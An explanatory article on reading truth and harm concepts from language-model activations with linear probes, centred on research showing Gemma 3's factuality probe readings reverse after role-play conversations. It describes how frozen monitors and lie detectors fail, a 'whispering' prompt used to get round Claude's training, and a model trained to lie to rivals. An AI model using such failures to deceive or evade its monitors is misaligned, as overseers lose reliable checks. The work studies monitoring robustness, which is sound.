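# How a language model's internal representations of truth, harm and user intent change during a conversation

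## How a concept is read from a model's activations

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce each next word. Researchers can read concepts from these activations by a method called probing. They record the activations for labelled examples, such as true and false statements or harmful and harmless requests, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the numbers. If the probe also works on new examples, the activations contain information about the label, even when the model's written reply gives no sign of it. Probes are therefore attractive as monitors for lying and misuse, and they take little compute to run.

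Researchers usually train probes on short inputs, such as a single statement or one question with its answer. But chatbot users hold long conversations, ask the model to play characters, and sometimes lead it step by step towards something it would refuse if they asked outright. A probe that works on short inputs may not work in these conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a probe's factuality readings in Google's model Gemma 3 were reversed after some conversations. Such a result could mean that the model now represents the facts differently, that the probe never measured factuality, or, in milder cases, that only the probe's cut-off is wrong.

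### Activations and the text before them

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to these vectors, so the vector at a token is the sum of its embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Here, an activation means the vector at one token and one layer. It has thousands of coordinates, and a single coordinate may not mean anything by itself, so probes use combinations of them.

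Part of each layer, called attention, moves information from one token's stream to another's, and in chat models only from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the answer is "Yes". The token "Yes" starts from the same embedding in every context. If the prompt contains nothing else, attention can add information only from the question. After a long conversation, it can also add information from every earlier message, so the activation at "Yes" differs even though the question and answer are identical. Some shift in the activation is therefore unavoidable, and finding one proves little. The important questions are whether the shift has a component along the direction that the probe reads, and whether true and false answers shift in the same way.

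The model's input also includes tokens from a chat template. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* describes the template for the Gemma models, in which each turn opens with a special token and the name of a role (user or model) and closes with another special token. The template has no separate role for standing instructions, which go inside the first user message. Every prompt therefore ends in the same few template tokens, and a researcher has to decide whether to read the activations there or at the content. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a probe for short-term versus long-term orientation reached about 93% accuracy at the template's final newline and 99.2% at the last token of the content. Lampinen and colleagues append each question to the conversation twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No" as the model's reply,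 and record the activation at that word. This gives them a reading for both the right and the wrong answer, regardless of which one the model would have produced.

### Two ways to get a direction

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation *h* by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant *b* to get a score, *w·h + b*. The weights *w* form a vector in the same space as the activations, and this vector is the probe's direction.

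The simplest way to choose *w* is the difference of class means, *w* = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation of the true examples and μ⁻ is the average activation of the false ones. The other standard method, logistic regression, treats σ(*w·h + b*) as the probability that an example is true, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. It adjusts *w* and *b* until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

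Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions for the same concept. Suppose truth lies along one direction, and an unrelated property of the sentences lies along another that is not at right angles to it. The unrelated property then adds noise to any reading along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from the noise because that separates the training examples better, so its direction differs from the truth direction. The difference of means still gives the truth direction, provided the other property varies independently of truth. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a "filter", the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, and the difference of means a "pattern", the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. A filter's tilt suits the noise in the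 training examples, so it may make readings less accurate if a conversation brings a different kind of noise.

### The first truth directions

The best-known early evidence for a truth direction comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Some earlier truthfulness probes had failed on sentences containing the word "not", which suggested that they were detecting something correlated with truth rather than truth itself. Marks and Tegmark wrote plain statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and recorded LLaMA-2 models' activations at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. In the two larger models, the activations for true and false statements separated cleanly. Probes trained only on number comparisons labelled more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly.

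Another experiment tested whether the model uses the direction, by adding it to the activations of false Spanish statements and checking whether the model then labeled them true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from the city statements closed 77% of the gap between the model's treatment of false and true statements, while the logistic-regression direction from the same data closed 13%.

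Even in this favourable setting, the direction depended on the data. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "x is larger than y" statements was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y" statements, so a probe fitted to the first kind would tend to swap true and false on the second. The 70-billion-parameter model had the same direction for both. Since every statement was simple and uncontroversial, the experiments could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

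In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed other sentences before the statement being tested and found that the truth readings changed in response. The readings often changed even when the added text was unrelated sentences or random characters. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) later proposed an explanation for where truth directions come from in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They built a one-layer model that develops such a direction because true statements in its training text tend to appear near other true statements, so tracking truth helps it predict what comes next. A direction that arises this way relates a statement to the text around it, which makes some dependence on context less surprising.

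### Threshold, AUROC and margin

A probe needs a threshold to turn its score into a decision. For a difference-of-means probe, a natural choice is the midpoint between the two classes' average scores, which *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses. Monitors for harmful requests more often base the threshold on a tolerable false-positive rate, α. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of harmless prompts and puts the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. For a 5% rate, 95% of the harmless prompts score at or below the threshold. The guarantee covers only prompts of the same sort. In the paper's test, a linear probe on Llama-2 with a threshold set on curated instructions flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users.

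AUROC evaluates a score without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards, so reversing the sign of the scores would make it perfect. *proxymate* (2026) proves that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, such as adding a constant to all of them, leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on that order.

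The margin compares the right and wrong answers to the same question. If φ(*q*, *a*) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, then Lampinen and colleagues define

margin = Σᵢ [φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁺) − φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁻)],

where *a*⁺ is the correct answer and *a*⁻ the wrong one. A negative margin means that the wrong answers score higher overall. The subtraction cancels anything that raises or lowers both answers equally. Since the margin is a sum, it also depends on how many questions there are, and a few strong reversals can hide among many questions that still read correctly.

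### What can happen to a fixed probe

In a simplified example, an activation has two coordinates. The probe's score is the first coordinate, and its threshold is 0. A true item has the activation (2, 0) and a false one has (−2, 0), so their scores are 2 and −2 and the margin is 4. Suppose a conversation then changes the activations in one of three ways while the probe stays frozen (it is not retrained).

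| Change | True item | False item | Margin | Reading at threshold 0 | What refitting recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 | Both correct | The same probe |
| Both move by −3 | (−1, 0) | (−5, 0) | 4 | Both "false" | Same direction, threshold −3 |
| Both rotate by 60° | (1, 1.73) | (−1, −1.73) | 2 | Both correct | Direction turned by 60°, margin 4 |
| The items swap places | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | −4 | Both wrong | Opposite direction, margin 4 |

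Real items scatter around such points. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) restates a standard result that AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2) if the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread. *d* is the gap between the class averages divided by the standard deviation within a class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 2 in every direction, the AUROC starts at 0.92. It stays at 0.92 after the move by −3, but falls to 0.76 after the rotation and to 0.08 after the swap.

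The move by −3 is an offset shift. With the scatter just described, it lowers the share of true items above the threshold from 84% to 31% but leaves the margin and the AUROC unchanged. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, observed this effect when they kept a probe for harmful prompts fixed and updated the model underneath it. In the worst case the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet no AUROC moved by more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 comparisons. Where updates had raised the false-positive rate, a new threshold set on stored harmless prompts brought it back to its target. Their experiment changed the model rather than the length of the conversation, but the arithmetic is the same. In a conversation, the offset may also differ from turn to turn, which can lower the AUROC when turns are pooled. For example, if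 the original pair is pooled with a copy moved by −5, the moved true item scores −3, below the unmoved false item at −2. The AUROC is then 1 within each turn but 0.75 over the two together.

In a rotation, the best direction turns by an angle θ. The frozen probe's margin is then 4 cos θ, which reaches 0 at 90 degrees and is negative beyond that. Resetting the threshold cannot recover the lost performance, but refitting the probe recovers all of it. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) measures this recovery as the AUROC of a probe fitted in the new setting minus that of the frozen probe on the same items. In the example, the difference is 0 for the offset shift, 0.16 for the rotation and 0.84 for the swap. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures the angle between truth vectors with and without context, and never finds an angle of zero. However, an angle is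 hard to convert into a loss of accuracy, because it gives coordinates in which the data hardly vary the same weight as the others. Ying and colleagues found that the plain cosine between two probes explained as little as 6% of the variation in AUROC on new data, while a cosine weighted by how the data vary explained at least 93% in every condition they tried.

The swap is harder to identify, because a 180-degree rotation of the axis would put the two items in exactly the same places. A rotation makes every question in the conversation read backwards, whereas in a swap the axis stays where it was and the model places these particular items on the other side of it. Refitting on the two items cannot distinguish these cases, because it returns the opposite direction and a perfect score in both.

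Unrelated control questions can show whether the truth axis turned or only the topic's items changed sides. Suppose a control pair, about something the conversation never touched, also started at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). If the axis turned, the control pair turned with it, and its margin on the original probe is now −4. If only the topic's items changed sides, the control margin is still 4, and the refitted probe classifies the topic perfectly but gets the controls backwards. In that case, fitting a probe on both pairs at once fails too, because each of the two points now holds one true and one false item. A real activation has thousands of other coordinates, and one of them may still separate all four items. The controls protect against a wrong diagnosis only to the extent that they resemble the topic in everything but subject. Refitting can also mislead, because a new probe may rely on a different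 cue in each context even if the representation of truth didn't change. For this reason, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) recommends reporting one frozen direction alongside the refitted ones.

All of this assumes that the probe read truth to begin with, but it may have read a confounder, a property that went together with truth in the training data. Suppose the two items have a small second coordinate, with the true item at (2, 0.5) and the false one at (−2, −0.5). The second coordinate represents truth, and the first represents which answer the model is supposed to give. For ordinary questions that is the true answer, so the coordinates agree on every training example, and the difference of means, (4, 1), mostly weights the first. If a user then asks for wrong answers, only the first coordinate flips, which puts the true item at (−2, 0.5) and the false one at (2, −0.5). A probe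 on the first coordinate now has a margin of −4, as after the swap, although the truth coordinate hasn't changed. Control questions don't reveal the problem, because the instruction reverses them as well. Fitting a probe on the old and new examples together does distinguish this case from a reversed truth axis. The class means become (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), so the probe's direction becomes the second coordinate, which ranks all the items correctly. If the truth axis had turned by 180 degrees, no linear probe could have separated the pooled items.

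Jayabahu produced such a case in Gemma-2-9B, which learned through reward training to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe fitted only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, while one fitted on both kinds had 1.000. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found a related fault in many published lie detectors, which track properties such as how likely a sentence is or whether it complies with instructions. Fitting a probe on both kinds of conversation requires labelled examples of the model answering falsely, which a developer may not have until they discover a first lie.

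## Conversations that reverse a factuality reading in Gemma 3

Researchers can get labelled false answers by asking a model for them. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind told Gemma 3 that it was "opposite day", a children's game in which people say the opposite of what they mean. They added questions from the game to the training set of a factuality probe, then applied the probe to long conversations. After a conversation about the model's own consciousness, and after another about the spiritual power of chakras, the probe scored wrong answers about the conversation's topic higher than right ones. Its readings for basic science questions hardly changed.

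### The questions and the probe

The main experiments use the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters. The researchers had a language model write yes-or-no test questions on each topic, then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became true. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. In the resulting sets, "Yes" is right as often as "No". This balance is important because the researchers read the activation at the answer word, where the most obvious difference between activations is whether the word is "Yes" or "No". A probe that detected only this difference would score 50%.

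Generic questions should have the same answer in any context. They cover basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. Topic questions are specific to the subject of each conversation. For example, one question for the consciousness conversation is whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

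The researchers train the probe, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, on 90% of the generic questions and test it on the other 10%. They never train it on topic questions, so its readings about consciousness or chakras are valid only if the direction it learned from generic questions carries over to those subjects.

### Opposite day

The researchers trained the first version of the probe only on questions in an empty prompt, then tested it after a short scripted conversation. In the conversation, the user announces opposite day, and the model plays along by replying that it is not opposite day. The model then answers two practice questions, saying that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun.

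With an empty prompt, right answers to held-out questions score clearly higher than wrong ones. The announcement alone shrinks the gap a lot, and after the practice questions the wrong answers score higher. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts falls from 99.0% to 11.8%, so it mostly follows the rule. The scores from an ethics probe, trained the same way on moral questions, also reverse.

Gemma probably still represents the facts, because it needs the right answer in order to give the wrong one so consistently. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the probe may have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give. In an empty prompt, that is also the true answer, because Gemma's training encourages factual answers.

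For the later experiments, the researchers therefore included each generic training question both in an empty prompt and after the opposite-day script, and labelled the factual answer as factual both times. A probe that tracks the expected answer gets about half of these examples wrong, because that answer is true in the empty prompt and false after the script. The probe can't fix this by also detecting whether it is opposite day. That signal would have to reverse the meaning of the first, and a linear probe can only add the two. A probe that does well in both contexts must use some other property that follows the facts. Jayabahu makes the same argument about the game with allies and rivals, in which no linear combination of the prescribed answer and the listener's role can fit the truth labels.

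That property may still be what the speaker believes rather than what is true. On opposite day, the speaker knows the facts and states the reverse, so the speaker's beliefs match the facts in both halves of the training set. The two would differ only if the model played someone who was sincerely wrong, and the training set contains no such speaker.

### The consciousness and chakra conversations

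*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) includes the consciousness conversation, a 49-turn, 43,000-word exchange between Murray Shanahan and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Shanahan opens by trying to get round Claude's training. He pretends to whisper, tells Claude that nobody will see a whispered reply, and asks for a story about its situation. Claude writes about an assistant named Charlie who longs to speak more freely. When Shanahan then asks about its consciousness, Claude replies that it is unsure, but that it has sensations perhaps comparable to emotions.

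Lampinen and colleagues, including Shanahan, used part of this exchange. They changed the model's name to Gemma and put Claude's messages in Gemma's turns, so Gemma processed them as its own earlier replies although it had written none of them.

A Gemini model wrote the chakra conversation for the experiment. In Hindu and Buddhist traditions, chakras are centres of spiritual energy in the body. The model's character in the conversation starts by describing the power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The researchers wanted a topic with less ambiguous correct answers than consciousness.

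In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stays roughly level while the margin for topic questions falls below zero. Gemma's own answers follow the same pattern. This is the share of questions that it answered correctly in each context:

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
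| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

After the chakra conversation, Gemma answers every chakra question incorrectly. Guessing would get 50% right, so Gemma is consistently giving the opposite answer. The change is less complete for consciousness, where Gemma still answers more than a third of the questions correctly.

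A simple lie detector would raise an alarm whenever a model outputs something that it represents as false. It would miss Gemma's false answers after the chakra conversation, because the probe scores them as factual.

In the consciousness conversation, the scores of right and wrong answers also both shifted somewhat towards "non-factual". A new threshold would correct that shift, but wrong answers would still score as more factual than right ones.

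The opposite-day confounder alone doesn't explain the reversal either. The researchers repeated the analysis with the first version of the probe, trained only with an empty prompt, and found similar reversals. Opposite-day training made the probe robust to opposite day but did little to prevent the reversals in the two long conversations.

Reading factuality from a different layer does little to avoid the reversal. Factuality becomes readable about a third of the way through the model, around layers 24 to 26. The reversal is already present there and persists through the later layers.

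### Why one rotation doesn't fit

The generic questions act as controls. If the conversation had rotated a truth axis shared by all questions, their readings would have reversed too, but only the topic margin became negative. It's more likely that the topic's answers switched sides of the axis, which stayed where it was for science facts. Consciousness and chakra questions may instead depend partly on dimensions that science questions hardly use, and the conversation may have rotated only those dimensions. The stable readings on science questions fit both explanations. Opposite day has a much broader effect, since it reverses the first probe's readings on the generic questions too.

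The generic readings may be less stable than they appear, because the researchers chose the probe's layer by its performance on held-out generic questions in the empty prompt, on opposite day and after the conversation they were studying. They did this to find the most faithful factuality direction available, but it also favours layers where generic readings stay stable through the conversation. This choice is unlikely to have created the contrast between generic and topic questions, because the generic readings stay above the topic readings at every layer where factuality is readable.

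The identity questions belong to the generic set, but Gemma's accuracy on them fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after the chakra conversation, while its accuracy on general facts fell only to 95.0%. This isn't very surprising, since a character that claims to be a god might well deny being a language model. But it means that the conversation affects more than questions about chakras, and that generic questions are a safe control only if they are far enough from the conversation's subject.

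The stability also depends on the method used to find the direction. Lampinen and colleagues tried Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022. Without using truth labels, CCS looks for a direction that gives consistent, opposite readings to the two possible answers to a question. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that labelled at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly in an empty prompt. After a long conversation, these directions were usually at or below chance on the topic questions, much like the supervised probe. But they were also often below chance on generic questions, despite their accuracy on such questions in an empty prompt.

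### Playing a role or changing a belief

Whether Gemma's beliefs changed depends on the definition of belief. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a model's beliefs by the answers it gives and the actions it chooses, so a belief shift is any change in these between an empty context and a longer one. By that definition, Gemma's beliefs about chakras clearly changed.

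Lampinen and colleagues doubt that this was a change of belief. They think the activations reorganise to fit the role the model is playing at that moment, without a more fundamental change in what it knows. Shanahan and Singler similarly describe chatbots as playing a character and refining the role as the conversation goes on. Several variations of the experiment are relevant to this interpretation, though a change of belief would explain some of the results about as well.

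The best evidence against gradual persuasion comes from an argument between two copies of a language model about whether they are conscious. A language model wrote the script, in which one copy argues for and the other against. After a few turns, the factuality reading on consciousness questions swings back and forth depending on which side Gemma is playing, even though everything both sides have said is still in the context. If Gemma were gradually being persuaded, the reading should settle or drift as the arguments accumulate, and it's hard to see why it would switch whenever the speaker does.

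The oscillation is strong evidence against a lasting change of belief. It is weaker evidence that the role causes the swings, because a model that only followed the most recent text would swing too.

In the story experiments, the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model's reply contains one that the researchers had generated with Gemini 2.5 and edited. After a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, the factuality readings on related questions barely changed. They moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that gains consciousness and has the same name as the tested model, but still much less than in the conversations. Text about a conscious AI in the context is therefore not enough to produce the full effect.

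It's less clear which difference between the stories and the conversations is responsible. The stories are both explicitly fictional and contained in a single reply, whereas in the conversations the model speaks as the character over many turns. A model that updated its beliefs sensibly would also give little weight to a story it knew was fiction, so both interpretations predict a weak effect. A cleaner test would keep the many turns of the chakra conversation but have the user say at the beginning that it is all a play.

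The researchers also checked whether the reversal was an artefact of giving Gemma another model's words. They repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the messages only where Gemma's replies required it. The readings reversed similarly. Lampinen and colleagues see this as consistent with role-play, since it seems to make no difference whether the model generates its part or passively follows a script. But a model that took its transcript as evidence about itself could also respond the same way in both cases. The experiment mainly makes the replayed conversations more credible as a stand-in for real ones.

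Another variation adds one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. The user tells the model that it has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its earlier responses. The model replies by criticising itself for reinforcing misleading ideas and cites examples. The topic margin then moves substantially back towards the correct answers, although it remains below zero. This one exchange undoes much of the conversation's effect, which suggests that the change was fairly shallow. However, a correction is also new evidence, which should move a belief too.

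This exchange also unexpectedly shrank the margin for generic questions, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The researchers suggest that criticising some of the model's answers might make it less confident in later ones, but they haven't tested this.

Role-play seems like the better description, mostly because of the two-sided argument. It also suggests that the probe may have been reading what the current speaker takes to be true. The chakra character sincerely holds false views, and opposite-day training doesn't include speakers like that. A probe for the speaker's beliefs would pass the opposite-day test, reverse on chakras and give the same readings on science facts, because believing in chakras doesn't commit anyone to unusual views about sound in a vacuum. In that case, the probe never measured truth itself, and Gemma may have represented the facts about chakras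 elsewhere throughout the conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues did not test this by fitting a new probe to topic questions from both the beginning and the end of a conversation. Jayabahu's results show that the true answer can still be recoverable when a reading reverses. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) seems to report a different result for personas. According to its summary post, role-play changes what a model says, while other interventions also change its underlying beliefs.

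### Other models and steering

The effect was weaker in smaller versions of Gemma 3. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the topic readings still reversed by the end of both conversations, though somewhat less strongly. In the 4-billion-parameter model, there was little reliable change. This could mean that larger models adapt their representations more readily. But the smallest model is also worse at using a long context, so it may have adapted less because it kept track of less of the conversation.

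Outside the Gemma family, the researchers tested only Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, and only on opposite day. Its factuality and ethics readings also reversed, though more noisily. The long conversations were not a useful test for Qwen because it answered 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty prompt, about the same as guessing, which left no reliable initial reading for a conversation to reverse. The results on consciousness and chakras therefore come only from Gemma models.

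A change in representations can also affect steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change what the model does. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a different direction, fitted at the token just before the answer, that predicts whether the answer will be "Yes" or "No". They again used generic questions, with and without opposite day, to fit it. In an empty prompt, steering along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to both the consciousness and the chakra questions, as expected.

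After the chakra conversation, the same intervention instead made Gemma more likely to answer "No". After the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely. A developer who had tested the intervention only in an empty prompt and after the consciousness conversation could reasonably have concluded that it worked in long contexts, but would have missed the reversal after the chakra conversation.

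The steering experiment used a direction from a different token position than the main experiments did, and the activation before an answer serves a different function from the activation at the answer. The steering result therefore doesn't show that Gemma uses the main experiments' factuality direction to choose its answers.

### Consequences for sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher decides in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions, called features, from unlabelled activations, and describes each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active, and then use that name wherever the feature appears.

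Lampinen and colleagues ran no experiments with SAEs, but they argue that their results make this last step risky. If a feature that is active on factual statements in short texts behaved like their probe, it would be active on false claims about chakras after the chakra conversation. Its name would then be wrong in that context, even if the SAE reconstructed every activation perfectly.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, describe a related problem with how SAEs learn their features. Leaving out some details, an SAE minimises

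Σₜ (‖*x*ₜ − *Dz*ₜ‖² + λ*R*(*z*ₜ)),

where *x*ₜ is the activation at token *t*, the columns of *D* are the feature directions, and *z*ₜ contains the strength of each feature at that token. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, *R*, that keeps most features inactive, and λ sets its weight.

The penalty treats each token separately. In Bayesian terms, minimising it amounts to assuming a prior probability for the features, and because the penalties add up over tokens, the prior is a product with one factor for each token:

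*P*(*z*₁, …, *z*_T) ∝ Πₜ exp(−λ*R*(*z*ₜ)).

This prior implies that the features at one token are independent of those at every other token, and that the number of active features has the same distribution late in a text as at the beginning.

Neither assumption matches what Lubana and colleagues measured in two language models. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew steadily with position in the text. Activations were also strongly related to earlier ones, and the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of an activation's variance. If an activation has more dimensions of variation than the SAE has active features, the SAE can assign different sets of features to two very similar activations. This could make a gradual change over a conversation look like a series of abrupt ones.

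Lubana and colleagues worry that the method may break up a smooth change, whereas Lampinen and colleagues worry that a feature may keep firing while its meaning changes. A long conversation could cause both problems at once.

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new, and only the new part goes through a standard SAE. They tried it on the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chatbot conversations. The predictable part clearly separated the user's text from the assistant's and followed a smooth path through each conversation. A measure of how much a path twists was about 2 for the predictable part and 25 to 30 for standard SAEs.

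If roles cause the readings in Gemma to reverse, a method that separates speakers so well might help detect when a reading is about to become unreliable. This is speculative, since most of the 350-token excerpts contained only one turn, and Lubana and colleagues did not test whether any feature kept its meaning through a reversal like the one after the chakra conversation.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that an SAE feature's effect depends on its context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, they used three kinds of SAE, removed each feature they tested from Gemma-2-2B's activations in many prompts, and recorded how the model's scores for the next token changed. Few features had one consistent effect. Features for factual attributes, such as which country a city is in, behaved more regularly than features for operations such as copying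 a word from earlier in the prompt, but even their effects usually spread over several directions. The prompts were short and the model answered them correctly, so a feature's effect can vary without a role or a long conversation.

Another approach is to train an SAE on the average activation over a turn, as *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) does, because some signals, including those related to personas, are spread over many tokens. Such features might make it easier to notice that the model has taken on a new role. They would still need testing at different points in a conversation, because a feature learned from turn averages may still mean something different ten turns later.

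### Limits and the missing mechanism

Each conversation needs its own set of balanced questions, so the researchers could examine only a few. The main result rests on two long conversations, both involving role-play or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). These conversations show that a reversal can happen, but not how often it happens when people use chatbots for coding, homework or advice.

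The consciousness questions also have answers that nobody can check the way one can check whether sound travels through a vacuum. Shanahan and Singler see little argument or evidence for taking Claude's claims of consciousness seriously, but they don't try to settle the philosophical question. If someone disputed the labels and swapped them, the margin would start negative and become positive. It would still reverse, but one could no longer describe the change as going from right to wrong. The chakra conversation is more convincing for this reason.

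Reading the activation at the answer word also has a drawback, because it shows how Gemma represents an answer that someone has already supplied and misses the earlier choice of that answer. Gemma's own accuracy changed along with the readings, but this is only a correlation.

Asking a question may also change what the researchers are trying to measure, because, as Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge, it could shift the role the model is playing. This might explain why the generic readings are so stable. A quiz question about sound in a vacuum could bring back the ordinary assistant, while a question about chakras keeps the mystical character in place. The mystical role would then affect every subject, but the science questions would keep switching it off. Researchers could test this by asking the science questions in the style of the conversation, for example by having the user ask the god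 whether sound travels through a vacuum.

Lampinen and colleagues did not identify the mechanism behind the reversals. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism in *Representations in Motion* by tracking representations across layers, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model true and false statements, told it either to be honest or to lie, and calculated a separate factuality direction for each instruction. The two directions were roughly parallel in the earlier layers, began to diverge at about layer 9, and were nearly opposite in the later layers. The model seems to compute the true answer and then transform it to follow the instruction.

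The left-right direction turned in the same way when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view. This fits well with the role-play interpretation, because it suggests that models have a general way of re-expressing what they know from someone else's perspective, and that lying is one use of it.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the attention heads responsible, which are the parallel units that make up each attention layer. They averaged head activations from the lying runs and substituted them into an honest run. Most heads had little effect, but replacing a handful in the middle layers reproduced most of the change in the answers, and the rotation grew along with it. Replacing the same number of random heads did almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the lying and the rotation probably have a common cause, but they don't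 claim that the rotation causes the lying.

This explains the opposite-day conversation better than it explains the chakra one. In the lying experiments, one instruction applies to every statement, so it makes sense that the whole factuality direction would rotate. In the chakra conversation, nobody tells Gemma to answer falsely, and only some subjects are affected. Yang and colleagues did find rotation without an instruction to lie, for example when the model played a salesperson who earns more by closing a sale. But they didn't study long conversations or test whether the readings for unrelated facts stayed the same while those for the salesperson's claims reversed.

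The two studies also differ in the layers at which the reversal appears. Yang and colleagues found layers where the true answer is readable in its normal direction before the rotation starts. Lampinen and colleagues found the topic readings already reversed at the first layers where their probe could read factuality. The two teams used different models and different ways of fitting directions, so it isn't clear whether the discrepancy reflects a difference between lying on instruction and playing a role.

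## Whether an inverted truth probe means the information is gone

When a truth probe inverts, the model's activations probably still contain information about which answers are true, so the inversion is not good evidence that the model has lost or hidden the truth. If the activations contained no such information, the AUROC would be about 0.5. An AUROC near 0 is only possible if something in the activations follows the truth closely.

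The probe may be detecting the answer the model is supposed to give, as on opposite day, rather than a representation of the truth. A person who already knew that the model was lying could reverse the reading and recover the truth. But a monitor is used to find out whether the model is lying, so its reading has to mean the same thing whether or not the model is honest.

Two studies from 2026 test whether such a reading can survive. *How Context Shapes Truth*, by Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, measures how added text changes the difference between activations for true and false answers. Jayabahu's study uses a game with allies and rivals. Neither study used long conversations like those in which Lampinen and colleagues saw readings reverse in Gemma 3, so they show what a reversal can mean but not which explanation applies to Gemma.

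### How added text turns and stretches a truth vector

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma start from a statement, such as a claim about geography or the plot of a film, and write four prompts about it. Two prompts tell the model to support the statement and two tell it to refute it. One prompt of each kind also includes a relevant text. They record the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the model replies. They count a reply as true if it supports a true statement or refutes a false one.

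At each layer, the truth vector *v* of a statement is the activation before the true reply minus the activation before the false reply. With *v*_c for the vector with the added text (the context) and *v*_nc for the vector without it, the two measures are

θ = arccos[(*v*_c · *v*_nc) / (‖*v*_c‖ ‖*v*_nc‖)]

relative magnitude = ‖*v*_c‖² / ‖*v*_nc‖².

The researchers average both over all statements in a dataset. An angle of 0 degrees means that the text left the direction unchanged, and 90 degrees means that the two directions have nothing in common. A relative magnitude above 1 means that the text moved the true and false activations further apart. Because the formula squares the lengths, a value of 1.20 corresponds to a distance about 10% larger. (Elsewhere the paper describes the measure as a plain ratio of distances, in which case it would be 20%.)

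If a frozen probe pointed along *v*_nc, the gap it registers between true and false would be multiplied by (‖*v*_c‖/‖*v*_nc‖) cos θ, which combines the two measures. At a relative magnitude of 1.20, the extra length makes up for a rotation of about 24 degrees. At 60 degrees, the probe would register 55% of the original gap.

The researchers tested the models Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral-Nemo (12 billion), Qwen3 (4 billion) and SmolLM3 (3 billion). The added texts were all documents rather than dialogues. They were fact-checking articles, film synopses, legal bills, company descriptions and short pieces of evidence, with average lengths from 51 to 658 words.

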